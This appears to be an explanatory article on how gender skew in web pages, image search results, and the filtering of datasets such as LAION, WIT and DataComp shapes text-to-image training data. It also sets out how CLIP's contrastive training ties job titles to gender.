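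To test whether those searches misrepresent real workers, the team matched 867 categories to US occupations. The census data gave the ages of women and men only for five broad industries, so the team could not compare individual jobs. In sales, women were older than men every year from 2019 to 2023, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. The same was true in production and services. In management, Google's age gap was larger than the real one every year. This is good evidence that the pictures misrepresent age, although an industry-wide average could hide jobs in which they are accurate.

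According to the paper, the age gap between men and women is starkest in occupations with high status and earnings. The correlations are real but small. The chance that the men in an occupation's pictures looked older than the women correlated at 0.11 with both its prestige and its median earnings, and each correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation between occupations. Each occupation has at most 100 or so pictures, so random variation may hide a somewhat stronger link. Still, correlations this small don't allow a prediction about any one prestigious job.

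Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) mostly accepted the findings. Marian Blanco Ruiz, a lecturer in audiovisual communication, linked them to the "male gaze", a film theory term for showing women from a heterosexual man's point of view. Blanco Ruiz also warned that the measuring tools are themselves biased and called for qualitative research that considers class and race.

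A second expert praised the methods, especially the use of census data and true ages, but noted that the study does not identify the mechanisms behind the bias and that its census data and participants came only from the United States. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist, stressed that people in Spain are exposed to the same distortions because they use the same international platforms.

Ana Macanovic wrote in a commentary published with the paper that AI models actively reproduce such biases rather than simply inheriting them (Nature Asia, 2025). The evidence for this claim comes from résumés written by ChatGPT and doesn't cover models that generate images.

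### Where the pictures come from and what ranking adds

The Google images in the 2024 study came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo websites. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that the bias comes partly from what people post on their blogs, and partly from the news that audiences read and the pictures that customers buy. They also expect people to prefer familiar, typical examples of a job. These explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them separately.

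Stock photography may matter more than its place on the list suggests, because bloggers, businesses and newspapers use stock pictures on their own sites, so one agency's idea of a typical engineer can appear on thousands of pages. In 2014, Getty Images, a large stock agency, and Lean In, a foundation that promotes women's careers, announced a joint effort to improve how stock photos depict working women. According to Kay and colleagues, the two organisations argued that existing pictures sexualised working women, sidelined them or put them in supporting roles.

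Google then ranks the available pictures. In an article from Stanford University, Guilbeault said that the search algorithm seems to be "privileging male content", and that this can't be due to a lack of pictures, since there are plenty of pictures of both women and men for every occupation in the study. He also called Google "just a routing system" that reflects the rest of the internet. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the algorithm's bias toward men comes from its users. He suggests that when people click on pictures of male bankers, similar pictures become more likely to appear in later searches.

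Kay and colleagues provide some evidence for the first step of this process. They showed people eight search results for an occupation and asked them to pick one for a business presentation. People were more likely to pick a picture that matched the majority gender in the job, even after the researchers accounted for how professional or attractive the person looked. In their model, when nine in ten workers are of one gender, a picture of that gender has roughly twice the odds of being picked as a picture of the other. If Google learns from such choices, the matching pictures will move up. But the experiment did not involve Google's ranking system, so it can't show how much clicks affect the ranking.

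The web can have plenty of pictures of women and still have more of men, so the share of men in search results may reflect the web's content, the search engine's ranking, or both. Suppose 60% of the suitable pictures on the web show men, and a picture of a man is twice as likely as one of a woman to reach the first page. Men will then make up 75% of the results, the same share that a neutral ranking would produce if 75% of the suitable pictures showed men. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the results with the pool of pictures that Google chose from. Neither Kay nor Guilbeault had data on that pool, and Kay and colleagues state that they could not distinguish the effect of web content from that of ranking.

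If ranking strongly favours men, women should be more common further down the results. Pew Research Center found that women appeared lower than men in the results for many jobs. But Guilbeault and colleagues' findings held when they accounted for each image's rank and when they collected more images per category, which suggests that women's underrepresentation extends beyond the top few pictures. These findings provide little evidence about pictures that never appear in the results.

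Datasets used to train AI models, such as LAION, take their images from web pages, not from Google's results, so they would contain any skew in the pages themselves but not the skew that Google's ranking adds. If ranking accounts for most of the 3.5-point gap, the web's pictures of occupations could be close to the US workforce on average, and Google's results would overstate their skew.

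## How web pages become training data

Dataset builders discard most of the pictures they collect. LAION's builders kept about one in ten of their initial image-text pairs, and WIT's builders kept about a quarter of the image uses they found on Wikipedia. Several audits have found that the discarded pictures show women and men in different proportions from the pictures kept, so filtering changes the gender skew. Some filters remove a larger share of the pictures of women, and others remove a larger share of the pictures of men.

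### From Wikipedia articles to WIT

In *WIT* (2021), Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues describe how they built the dataset at Google. They began with about 124 million Wikipedia pages in 279 languages and extracted about 150 million records, each with an image, the texts attached to it and some information about the page. Three kinds of text can come with an image:

- The caption below the picture is the rarest, with about 24 million examples, but usually the most relevant.
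- The description on the image's own Wikimedia page appears in over 138 million records, though most of these descriptions are uninformative.
- Alt text appears in over 121 million records, but in most cases it is only the name of the image file.

The text paired with a picture affects whether the picture links gender to work. One photograph in WIT has the description "Blaine Luetkemeyer, member of the United States House of Representatives", which states the job but indicates gender only through the first name. WIT also includes a short description of each page, which in a biography usually names the occupation. A developer who trains on captions alone will have many portraits with no job attached. Adding the page descriptions would link most of those portraits to an occupation, and so bring in the biographies' heavy skew towards men.

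Srinivasan and colleagues then removed small images, maps, placeholders and anything without a licence that permits research. They also cut most copies of very common images such as flags, logos and insignia, and dropped languages with fewer than 12,000 records. Filters for pornography, violence and profanity removed less than 0.2%. None of these rules refers to gender, and they probably have little effect on the skew.

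The final dataset has 37.6 million records but only 11.5 million different images, so the average image appears about three times. A person with articles in twenty languages can appear twenty times. Women's biographies exist in about as many languages as men's, so this repetition shouldn't change the overall skew much, but it gives famous people more weight.

Wikimedia later released its own version, with about 6.5 million image files. For privacy, it left out pictures in which a face covers more than 10% of the image, according to *wit base*, the dataset's description page on Hugging Face. That rule removes close-up portraits, including the main picture in many biographies. A model trained on this version would be trained on a larger share of pictures showing people at a distance or in groups, and the gender skew may differ from that in Google's version.

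### From the web archive to LAION

LAION's pictures come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived public web pages since 2008. Each of its roughly monthly snapshots covers around 3 billion pages. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues searched the code of these pages for images with alt text (*LAION-5B*, 2022). They ignored visible captions and the surrounding article, so a photograph under the heading "Meet our engineers" is paired with the word "engineer" only if the alt text contains it.

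They then detected the language of each text, downloaded the images, and dropped texts of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes. Finally, they used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each text matched its image. If I and T are CLIP's lists of numbers for the image and the text, the score is their cosine similarity:

score = (I · T) / (|I| × |T|)

The score is higher when the lists point in similar directions. The team discarded English pairs scoring below 0.28 and other pairs scoring below 0.26, which removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion pairs. Of the 5.85 billion that remained, 2.32 billion had English text.

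The mix of websites affects the gender skew before any filter does. In a similar crawl, the most common kinds of site included shops, image hosts, technology sites and personal blogs. A clothing shop may add thousands of pictures of women but none of women at work. This would lower the dataset's overall skew but not the skew among pictures of engineers or plumbers.

Website owners write alt text for blind visitors who use screen readers, or to help search engines find the page, and many don't write it. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular home pages, where 22.1% of images had no alt text. Of the images that had it, 10.9% had an uninformative phrase such as "blank".

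Writers may also be more likely to mention gender when it seems unusual for the job. This would explain why Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller share of women among engineers whose captions did not mention gender. Captions must have mentioned gender more often for women, as in "female engineer", than for men, so the word "engineer" on its own goes with an even larger majority of men.

LAION distributes links rather than image files, so some pictures disappear before anyone trains on them. By September 2022, Girrbach and colleagues could still download 90.7% of the pairs in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller version. If small blogs vanish faster than large shops, the loss will change the mix of pictures, but it is hard to guess whether this would increase or reduce gender bias.

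### What CLIP scores remove

The best evidence on CLIP filtering comes from *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), which lets researchers compare ways of choosing training data. The project collected about 88 billion links with alt text from Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. After safety checks and other cleaning, it released a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. At the largest scale, the best filter raised a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by 6.9 percentage points over no filter.

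Hong and colleagues measured how a CLIP filter changes the balance of men and women in this pool. They took 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest scores. In a sample of 100,000 images, Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, detected exactly one face in about 11,000. Among these, pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after.

The team also labelled faces by comparing them with photographs of people who had stated their own gender. The skews below and Rekognition's pass rates follow from the figures Hong and colleagues report.

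| Labelling method | Women's pictures kept | Men's pictures kept | Skew before | Skew after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | about 25% | about 29% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Comparison with reference photographs | 25% | 28% | 0.11 | 0.16 |

A difference of three or four points in pass rates raised the skew by 0.05 to 0.07. With this many pictures, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who looked younger than 20, girls and women passed more often than boys and men, but above that age the pattern reversed. The filter therefore probably widens the age gap between the women and men who remain.

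The filter can discard more pictures of women while raising the share of captions that mention them. Of the pairs whose text included "woman" or "women", 61% passed, compared with 30% of all pairs and 48% of those with English text. A caption like "woman holding a cup" should score well whatever the photograph is for, because it describes what is visible, while a photograph of a female accountant with the alt text "our Leeds office" should score badly.

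Hong and colleagues also found signs of stereotyping. Pairs with "technology" or "career" in the text passed more often when the text also mentioned men, and pairs with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when it mentioned women. If this holds for jobs, a picture of a woman in technology is less likely to reach the training data than a similar picture of a man. But the list of words most favourable to men also includes "Texas" and "comfortable", and words could qualify with only 100 examples, so some of these differences are probably noise.

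Images from stock photo sites passed the CLIP filter at the highest rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. These sites describe their pictures clearly so that customers can find them. Filtering with CLIP therefore gives more weight to the stock agencies' idea of what a typical nurse or manager looks like.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether CLIP responds to gender itself or whether pictures of men more often come from sites with good alt text. The resulting dataset is the same either way, but a less biased scoring model would help in the first case and do little in the second. OpenAI has also never released CLIP's training data, so researchers can't check whether the filter simply favours pictures similar to those in it.

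### Safety filters and DALL-E 2

OpenAI removed violent and sexual images before training DALL-E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly every such image, even if they also caught many harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break any rule.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first model produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI doesn't say how many images it generated for this prompt, so the size of the change is uncertain. But because only the training data differed, this is better evidence of a causal effect than a resemblance between a dataset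 and a model's output.

OpenAI also counted words in the captions and found that the filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "man" would have made up about 52% of the mentions afterward, a skew of 0.04. That shift is small compared with the change in the pictures of chief executives. Perhaps the filters removed a larger share of women from business pictures than from the dataset as a whole, or perhaps the model amplified a small difference.

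OpenAI suggests two reasons why the filters removed more images of women. The web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. Both could be true, and a strict threshold would increase the effect of either one because it removes more borderline pictures.

To correct the skew, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one. It then gave each remaining image a weight:

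weight = P(full | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts as four copies during training. Images similar to those the filters removed therefore count for more. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values, and the model's output moved much closer to the unfiltered model's.

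Reweighting restores the proportions of the original data, which already had more male chief executives. It also can't bring back the pictures the filters removed, only repeat the ones that are left. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for particular kinds of content, such as graphic sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists bias against generating women as one reason for the change.

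Other dataset builders have handled unsafe images differently. Schuhmann and colleagues flagged about 3% of LAION-5B as unsafe but left most of those images in so that users could decide. Gadre and colleagues removed about 19% of the image-text pairs downloaded for DataComp, a far larger share than OpenAI removed. Hong and colleagues started with the pool that remained and found a surplus of men in it before CLIP filtering. If Gadre and colleagues' filter also removed more images of women than of men, it could account for part of that surplus.

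### Duplicates and quality scores

Copies of a popular stock photograph usually have different addresses and alt texts on different websites. Gadre and colleagues removed repeated image-text pairs only when both the address and the text were the same, so most such copies would stay in the pool. The most widely used picture of a nurse would then appear in the pool many more times than a picture used on only one clinic's website.

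Removing near-duplicates solves this problem but can have side effects. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested SemDeDup, which groups similar images and keeps one from each set of near-duplicates. They used it to cut LAION-400M in half, then trained CLIP models on the full and reduced versions and tested how well the models recognised 52 kinds of person in photographs. The average gap in accuracy between masculine-looking and feminine-looking people rose from 10.4 percentage points with the full dataset to 11.3 with the reduced one.

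The team seems to have trained only one model on each version, so a change of 0.9 points could be due to chance. But they also applied the method ten times to a smaller set of photographs with gender labels, and the share of people not labelled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% on average. This result is small but more reliable, and it suggests that removing near-duplicates can slightly increase a skew towards men.

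Selecting images for visual appeal seems to favor those whose captions mention women. LAION used a model called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to select attractive images, and Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on them. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared the captions of about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 with those of the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. Captions in the higher-scoring group mentioned women more often than expected by chance, and men less often.

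The ratings used to build the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, and Taylor and colleagues link its scoring pattern to the male gaze in Western art. The predictor also gave high scores to painted portraits. A score that is higher for pictures of women as subjects for portraits or fashion could increase the number of women in a dataset without adding any women in jobs such as plumbing, and could reduce the share of women who are shown at work.

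Developers still use such scores. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a set of LAION images with new captions. An aesthetic threshold used in building the set cut 39.1 million images to 26.5 million. The low-scoring images tended to have little colour or a lot of text.

### How much comes from Wikipedia

Very little of LAION seems to come directly from Wikipedia or from Wikimedia Commons, the media library that supplies most of Wikipedia's pictures. Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a searchable database of 12.1 million LAION images with high aesthetic scores. The writer Andy Baio used it to count images by web domain and found that about 74,000, or 0.6%, came from Wikimedia. Pinterest supplied 8.5%, blogs hosted by WordPress 6.8%, and the stock photo agency 123RF about 4%.

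The database behind Baio's count covers only about 2% of the 600 million images used in the last stages of Stable Diffusion's training, and its high aesthetic threshold may have favoured some websites over others. Baio also counted a Wikimedia picture as Pinterest's if the crawler found it there, so Wikimedia could be the original source of more than 0.6%.

WIT, a dataset built from Wikipedia, has about 5.5 million English image-text pairs, roughly 0.24% of the number in LAION-5B. Wikipedia's pictures enter LAION with their alt text, not their captions. This alt text is often only a file name, so a CLIP filter would probably discard many of the pictures.

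Such a small share can hardly affect the overall skew. If faces from English Wikipedia, with their skew of 0.36, made up 1% of the faces in an otherwise balanced dataset, the dataset's skew would be 0.004. Wikipedia could still matter for a rare occupation with few other pictures online, but it matters for LAION mainly as an example of how a well-documented website depicts people.

Wikipedia matters far more to a model trained on WIT. Srinivasan and colleagues used WIT to train a model that finds the image matching a text. But "WIT" in a model's documentation doesn't always mean the Wikipedia dataset, because OpenAI gave the same abbreviation to WebImageText, the private dataset used to train the original CLIP. Schuhmann and colleagues list the two datasets separately.

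Wikimedia Commons is also a source for datasets that avoid copyrighted material. The company Spawning built one such dataset, PD12M, by selecting 12.4 million public-domain images from about 38 million candidates. Its paper *The Making of PD12M* mentions Commons among the sources. According to Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance*, the set leaves out images whose licences require attribution or sharing under the same terms. Many recent photographs on Commons have such licences, so the remaining images are likely to include more old pictures, although Spawning also filtered out historical documents. Old pictures tend to show men at work.

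### Why image search is only indirect evidence

Google's image results can differ from training data partly because of how Google ranks them and how researchers use them. Guilbeault and colleagues gave every category equal weight in their averages, however common it is on the web. A crawl, by contrast, takes whatever is on the pages, so common subjects make up most of the dataset.

Suppose 95% of the pictures of welders show men and 80% of the pictures of fashion models show women. The skews are 0.9 and −0.6, and a study that weights both jobs equally would report an average of 0.15. If a crawl collected 1,000 pictures of welders and 9,000 of fashion models, the overall skew would be −0.45. The average can therefore lean towards men or women depending on how the jobs are weighted, even when the skew for each job stays the same.

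Google and LAION also link pictures to different text. Google can return a picture for "welder" because of words elsewhere on the page or because users clicked on it. In LAION, the same picture might have the alt text "Dave at the workshop", and a model would not learn from it what a welder looks like. Google's results can therefore show that the web's pictures of a job are skewed, but not how many of those pictures are paired with the job's name in the training data.

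### What developers disclose

Researchers could study Stable Diffusion's sources because LAION published its links and Stability AI named the datasets. Both organizations have since faced lawsuits over copyrighted images, and LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023 after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in it. Taylor and colleagues think this scrutiny may explain why developers have become more secretive. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, Stability AI says only that its wide variety of training material included "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". That description doesn't reveal which websites supplied the images, or whether the filters removed more images of women than of men.

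Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training content when they release a new general-purpose model in the EU. For models released earlier, developers have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, the summary must name large public datasets and list the most heavily scraped web domains. It could therefore show that a developer used LAION or took pictures from Wikimedia, but it does not have to include how many women and men appear in them, so measuring the skew still requires access to the images and their captions.

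## Who appears in the finished datasets

Girrbach and colleagues found more men than women in LAION-400M, though the gap is much smaller than in Wikipedia's pictures. However, software did nearly all of the labelling, and smaller datasets that people labelled by hand show larger gaps.

### How the LAION-400M audit worked

The team first ran YOLO11, a program that draws a box around each person it detects. They set it to accept doubtful detections because they could discard false ones later but could not recover people it had missed. One annotator then checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5%. In 10%, a box surrounded something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5%, at least one person had no box.

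The detector drew about 277 million boxes. The team discarded those with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size the software's gender labels no longer reliably matched human labels. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

The team had three vision-language models (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) label a sample of 3 million boxes. All three assigned the same label to about 2.2 million of them, or 73%. Much of the disagreement was over when to use the label "unclear", since there is no common standard for what counts as a visible sign of gender.

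The classifier that labelled the whole dataset was trained on 80,000 boxes, split equally among "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". Its test accuracy of 97.2% is weak evidence of how well it labels boxes like the 27% on which the models disagreed.

### More men than women, and seldom together

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The rest show both or give no clear sign of gender. Excluding those boxes, men are about 55% of the people, a skew of 0.09, compared with 0.36 for faces in English Wikipedia. The team found a similar composition in CC12M, another web dataset with 12 million image-text pairs, so the result is probably not specific to LAION.

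Only 17% of the images show both men and women. Alt text describes a whole image, not each person in it. If a photograph of a woman and a man has the alt text "nurse at work", a model can't learn from the text which of them is the nurse, so the example does little to tie the word to either gender. If only the woman is in the picture, "nurse" is paired with a woman. Most of LAION's pictures of people show only men or only women, which gives models many chances to learn which words go with which gender.

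### Topics and crime words

To find out what women and men appear with, Girrbach and colleagues had InternVL3 write a description of each person. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that find recurring patterns in data, to match the descriptions to a list of 2,392 topics. They scored each pairing of a group and a topic by its pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(group and topic) / (P(group) × P(topic))]

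The PMI is 0 if the topic is as common in the group as in the whole dataset, and positive if it is more common. For example, if a group accounts for 10% of the descriptions and a topic for 2%, they would occur together in 0.2% by chance. If they occur together in 0.4%, that is twice the rate expected by chance, so the PMI is log 2, or about 0.69.

Sports such as ice hockey, football and martial arts were more often among the top topics for men, while culture, archaeology and traditional music were strongly associated with women. The team scored these associations separately for seven perceived racial or ethnic groups. The 20 strongest topics for white men include "management" and "business and finance". The 20 strongest for white women include no business topics, but do include "beauty pageants", "weddings" and "pregnancy and childbirth".

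These associations come from model-written descriptions, not from the alt text that CLIP or Stable Diffusion learned from. The topic matching is also crude. "Java (programming language)" is a top topic for Southeast Asian people because of the Indonesian island, and "condiments & dressings" is one for white women, perhaps because the descriptions mention dresses. The broad contrast between sport and culture is therefore more believable than any single topic.

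The team searched the original alt text for 63 crime-related words, including "burglar", "fraud" and "suspect". Men's share of the matching pictures was 57% higher than their share of the dataset. Men are probably between 50% and 55% of the people in the comparison, so they would be roughly 80% to 85% of the people pictured with crime words.

The skew in crime-related images disadvantages men. Earlier tests of CLIP, reviewed by Girrbach and colleagues, found that it wrongly assigned men to crime-related categories more often than it did women. Men also commit most recorded crime, so the images don't necessarily exaggerate men's share of crime. Some of the crime-related words are also ambiguous. "Battery" matches advertisements for electronics, and "assassin" matches films and video games.

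The tone of the alt text doesn't consistently favour one gender. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% of those for pictures of women. But a hate-speech detector gave high scores more often to captions for pictures of women. That detector was trained specifically on hate speech against women and immigrants, and many of its high scores went to pornographic content.

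### Can models trained on web data audit web data?

The models that labelled LAION were themselves trained on web pictures, so they may share the biases they are meant to measure. Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, used software to label age and gender in an older dataset and warned that their own model was not fair to all groups. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, call this a chicken-or-egg problem. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Birhane and Prabhu compared results from different age and gender models on the same dataset and found high disagreement.

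Girrbach and colleagues address this concern by checking the detector and the classifier separately. In two datasets with human labels, the detector found women and men about equally well, doing slightly better on men in one and on women in the other. For the gender labels, the team chose three models with different language components and training data to make shared mistakes less likely. Their classifier agreed with the human labels for 95% of people in one of the two datasets and 90% in the other, FACET.

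The team attributes the lower figure to mistakes in FACET's human labels. They looked at some of the disputed pictures and found labels that seemed wrong. They also note that several other models disagreed with 10% to 13% of FACET's labels. This is weaker evidence, because models with a shared bias would disagree with people in the same way.

The strongest evidence that classifier errors don't explain the gap is that the classifier never confused women with men in the human check of 648 images. With a sample that size, the true rate of such confusions is probably below about 1%, far too low to account for seven percentage points. The boxes labelled "mixed" or "unclear" could contain more errors. They are about 23% of the total, and women would have to be about 65% of the people in them to close the gap. That seems unlikely, although some of these boxes contain several people or none.

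The audit's overall count of women and men is therefore fairly reliable. Its labels are less reliable for particular occupations, because the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing. If it labels a masked firefighter as a man because of the uniform, it introduces the stereotype that the audit is meant to measure. Such cases may be rare in the whole dataset but common in jobs with helmets, masks or heavy protective clothing.

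### Datasets labelled by people

For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues had people label a sample of Conceptual Captions, an earlier web dataset with 3.3 million image-text pairs. Their labels, called PHASE, cover 35,347 people in 18,889 images. Three workers judged each person's gender from a cropped picture, so that the surroundings would not influence them, and all three agreed in 92.5% of cases. They labelled 63.6% of the people as men and 35.1% as women.

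Women and men also did different things in these pictures. Workers described 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, while 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men were playing sports.

Conceptual Captions replaced names in the alt text with general terms, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". A portrait originally captioned with only a name could therefore end up with a job title. This gives a model more pictures from which to learn what an actor looks like, and it passes on any gender skew among the famous people whose names were replaced.

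COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a smaller dataset with captions written by annotators. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had workers label 28,315 people in it by gender. The workers labeled 47.4% as men, 23.7% as women and 26.6% as "unsure", and did not agree on the rest.

Men make up 67% of the people labelled as either men or women in COCO and 64% in PHASE, the crawled dataset. These figures don't support the idea that crawling the web produces a larger gender gap than careful collection. Garcia and colleagues conclude that PHASE is less balanced because its gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points, compared with 23.7 in COCO. But COCO's large "unsure" group lowers the percentages of both men and women, which narrows the gap between them.

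Many researchers have avoided hand labelling by inferring gender from COCO's captions. *Men Also Like Shopping* introduced this method, and *REVISE* (2020), a tool for measuring bias in image datasets, also uses it. A picture counts as male if at least one caption says "man" and none says "woman", and as female if the reverse is true.

Zhao and colleagues compared gender labels derived from captions with labels assigned by workers. The two sets contradicted each other in only 1.4% of the pictures that had a caption-based label, but another 32.3% of those pictures had no single clear gender, for example because the person was too small or because both women and men were present. The caption method correctly labelled only a third of the 10,780 pictures to which the workers could assign one gender. Audits based only on text can therefore miss most of the people. Alt text from the web is likely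 to be worse for this purpose than COCO's captions, which annotators wrote to describe the pictures.

ImageNet is older than these datasets and has no captions. Its builders searched the web for pictures to illustrate thousands of nouns, then had workers remove the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues had people label 100 pictures from each of 139 categories of person. Some categories were mostly male and others mostly female, but women were underrepresented overall. The team suggests that the workers could have added to the bias from the search results, because people more readily accept a picture as an example of a category when it fits the stereotype.

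Girrbach and colleagues report overall figures for ImageNet based on Dulhanty and Wong's software-generated labels. The table compares these with figures for the other datasets, counting only people labelled as men or women in the skew.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Men among those labelled | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Software | 55% | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 common categories | Software | 58% | 0.17 |
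| Conceptual Captions (PHASE) | People | 64% | 0.29 |
| COCO | People | 67% | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, categories of person | Software | 69% | 0.38 |

All five have more men than women. The two ImageNet figures suggest that pictures collected to illustrate a kind of person are more skewed than pictures in which people happen to appear, since only three of the 1,000 common categories are kinds of person. COCO does not fit this pattern, because two-thirds of the people in it are men even though its builders chose pictures for the objects in them.

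At least about half of the ten-point difference in men's share between LAION and PHASE must come from the pictures or from how each team selected people. The LAION classifier agreed with PHASE's human labels 95% of the time, so using software instead of human labels could change men's share by at most about five percentage points on the same people. LAION may have more pictures from clothing shops, for example, and Garcia and colleagues excluded drawings and boxes with several people. Neither team tested these explanations.

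### Gender cues outside the person

Counting women and men misses differences in how pictures show them. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured these differences by training classifiers to predict gender from altered pictures. If a classifier can still predict gender when the person is hidden, the rest of the picture must differ between women and men.

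The team measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher "female" score to a random picture of a woman than to a random picture of a man. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. These are their results for COCO.

| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The picture with the person's exact shape covered | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
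| The person's silhouette only | 74.8% |
| The picture with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of the person's joints | 64.8% |
| The size and position of the person only | 58.0% |
| The average colour of the picture | 58.0% |

The objects that most strongly indicated a man included skateboards, ties and snowboards, while hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears indicated a woman. The poses the classifier rated most male were small and active, and those it rated most female were larger and still, which fits the contrast between sports and posing in PHASE. Average colour probably helps predict gender because many men in COCO are on grassy sports fields and many women appear close up. Colour is a weak cue by itself, though, since an AUC of 58% is only a little better than guessing.

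Meister and colleagues found similar results when they used equal numbers of women and men. A dataset could therefore have a gender skew of 0 among its engineers and still show the men operating machines and the women smiling at the camera. The team cautions that such cues aren't always harmful and that a model trained for another task may not use them.

A gender classifier may also rely partly on these cues, such as whether a person is holding an umbrella or running across a field, so it is unclear exactly what it detects. The LAION classifier received only the box around each person, which removes most of the background but leaves clothing, pose and anything the person is holding.

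The size difference could also affect the LAION count. In COCO, women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. If men are also smaller in LAION's pictures, excluding boxes with a side under 30 pixels removed more men than women, and the true gap is wider than 42% to 35%. PHASE shows no large difference in size between women and men, but Garcia and colleagues had already excluded the people who appeared smallest in the pictures.

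## How a model learns to tie gender to an occupation

A model trained on a dataset like LAION learns to associate genders with the job titles they appear with. CLIP and diffusion models learn these associations in different ways, and a diffusion model's settings can strengthen them after training.

### What CLIP's training rewards

During training, CLIP receives a batch of N image-text pairs and has to work out which text belongs to which image. Its score for image i and text j, written s(i, j), is their cosine similarity divided by a small number called the temperature, which magnifies small differences. The model turns these scores into probabilities:

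P(text i | image i) = exp(s(i, i)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, N))]

P(image i | text i) has the same form, except that the sum runs over the images. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, combines the two probabilities, as *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains:

loss = −½ × average over i of [log P(text i | image i) + log P(image i | text i)]

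To find the scores that minimise this loss, suppose the text is "plumber". One image in the batch came with that text, and the others are random draws from the dataset. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given image is the match is proportional to P(image | "plumber") / P(image), which is how much more common the image is with this text than in general. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true chances, so exp(s) must be proportional to that ratio. The same argument for one image and N texts shows that the constant of proportionality must be the same for every image and text. Taking logs gives

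ideal score = log [P(image and text) / (P(image) × P(text))] + constant

The first term is the pointwise mutual information that Girrbach and colleagues used to measure which topics are associated with which groups in LAION. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states the result for the kind of loss CLIP uses, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives it for two common forms of contrastive training.

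Suppose 90% of the "plumber" pictures show men, in a dataset whose single-gender images are 55% men, about the same as the share of men among people in LAION-400M. If the pictures differed only in gender, the ideal score for a man would exceed the ideal score for a woman by

ln(0.90 / 0.55) − ln(0.10 / 0.45) = 0.49 − (−1.50) ≈ 2.0

Given one picture of a man and one of a woman, a model with these scores would put the odds that the man is the plumber at e^2.0 to 1, or about 7 to 1.

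With a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 2.0 in the score is a gap of only 0.02 in cosine similarity. That can still determine whether an image passes LAION's cutoff of 0.28 for English pairs. A picture of a male plumber might have a similarity of 0.29 and be kept, while a similar picture of a female plumber has 0.27 and is removed.

The ideal score depends on how an occupation's share of men compares with that in the rest of the dataset. If the dataset were 68% men, like the faces in English Wikipedia, the same occupation with 90% men would have a gap of 1.4 instead of 2.0. An occupation with equal numbers of women and men would lean slightly towards women in either dataset. If men outnumbered women by the same ratio in every subject, CLIP would therefore not tie any particular job to men.

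### Where real training departs from the ideal

A real model can't give every image-text pair its ideal score, because cosine similarity only runs from −1 to 1 and CLIP has to fit all its associations into fixed-length lists of numbers. Words used in similar ways end up with similar lists, so a rare job title probably takes on some of the gender association of similar but more common ones.

Small samples also distort the scores. If a dataset has ten pictures of people in a rare trade and all ten show men, the ideal score for a woman is minus infinity. The model can't reach that, but training pushes it in that direction even if women are missing only by chance.

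Gender should matter less when a picture shows the person at work. Someone repairing a pipe under a sink is likely to be a plumber whether the person is a man or a woman, so the ideal gap between the two pictures could be much smaller than 2.0. The gap should be larger for a plain portrait, which has few other clues to the person's occupation.

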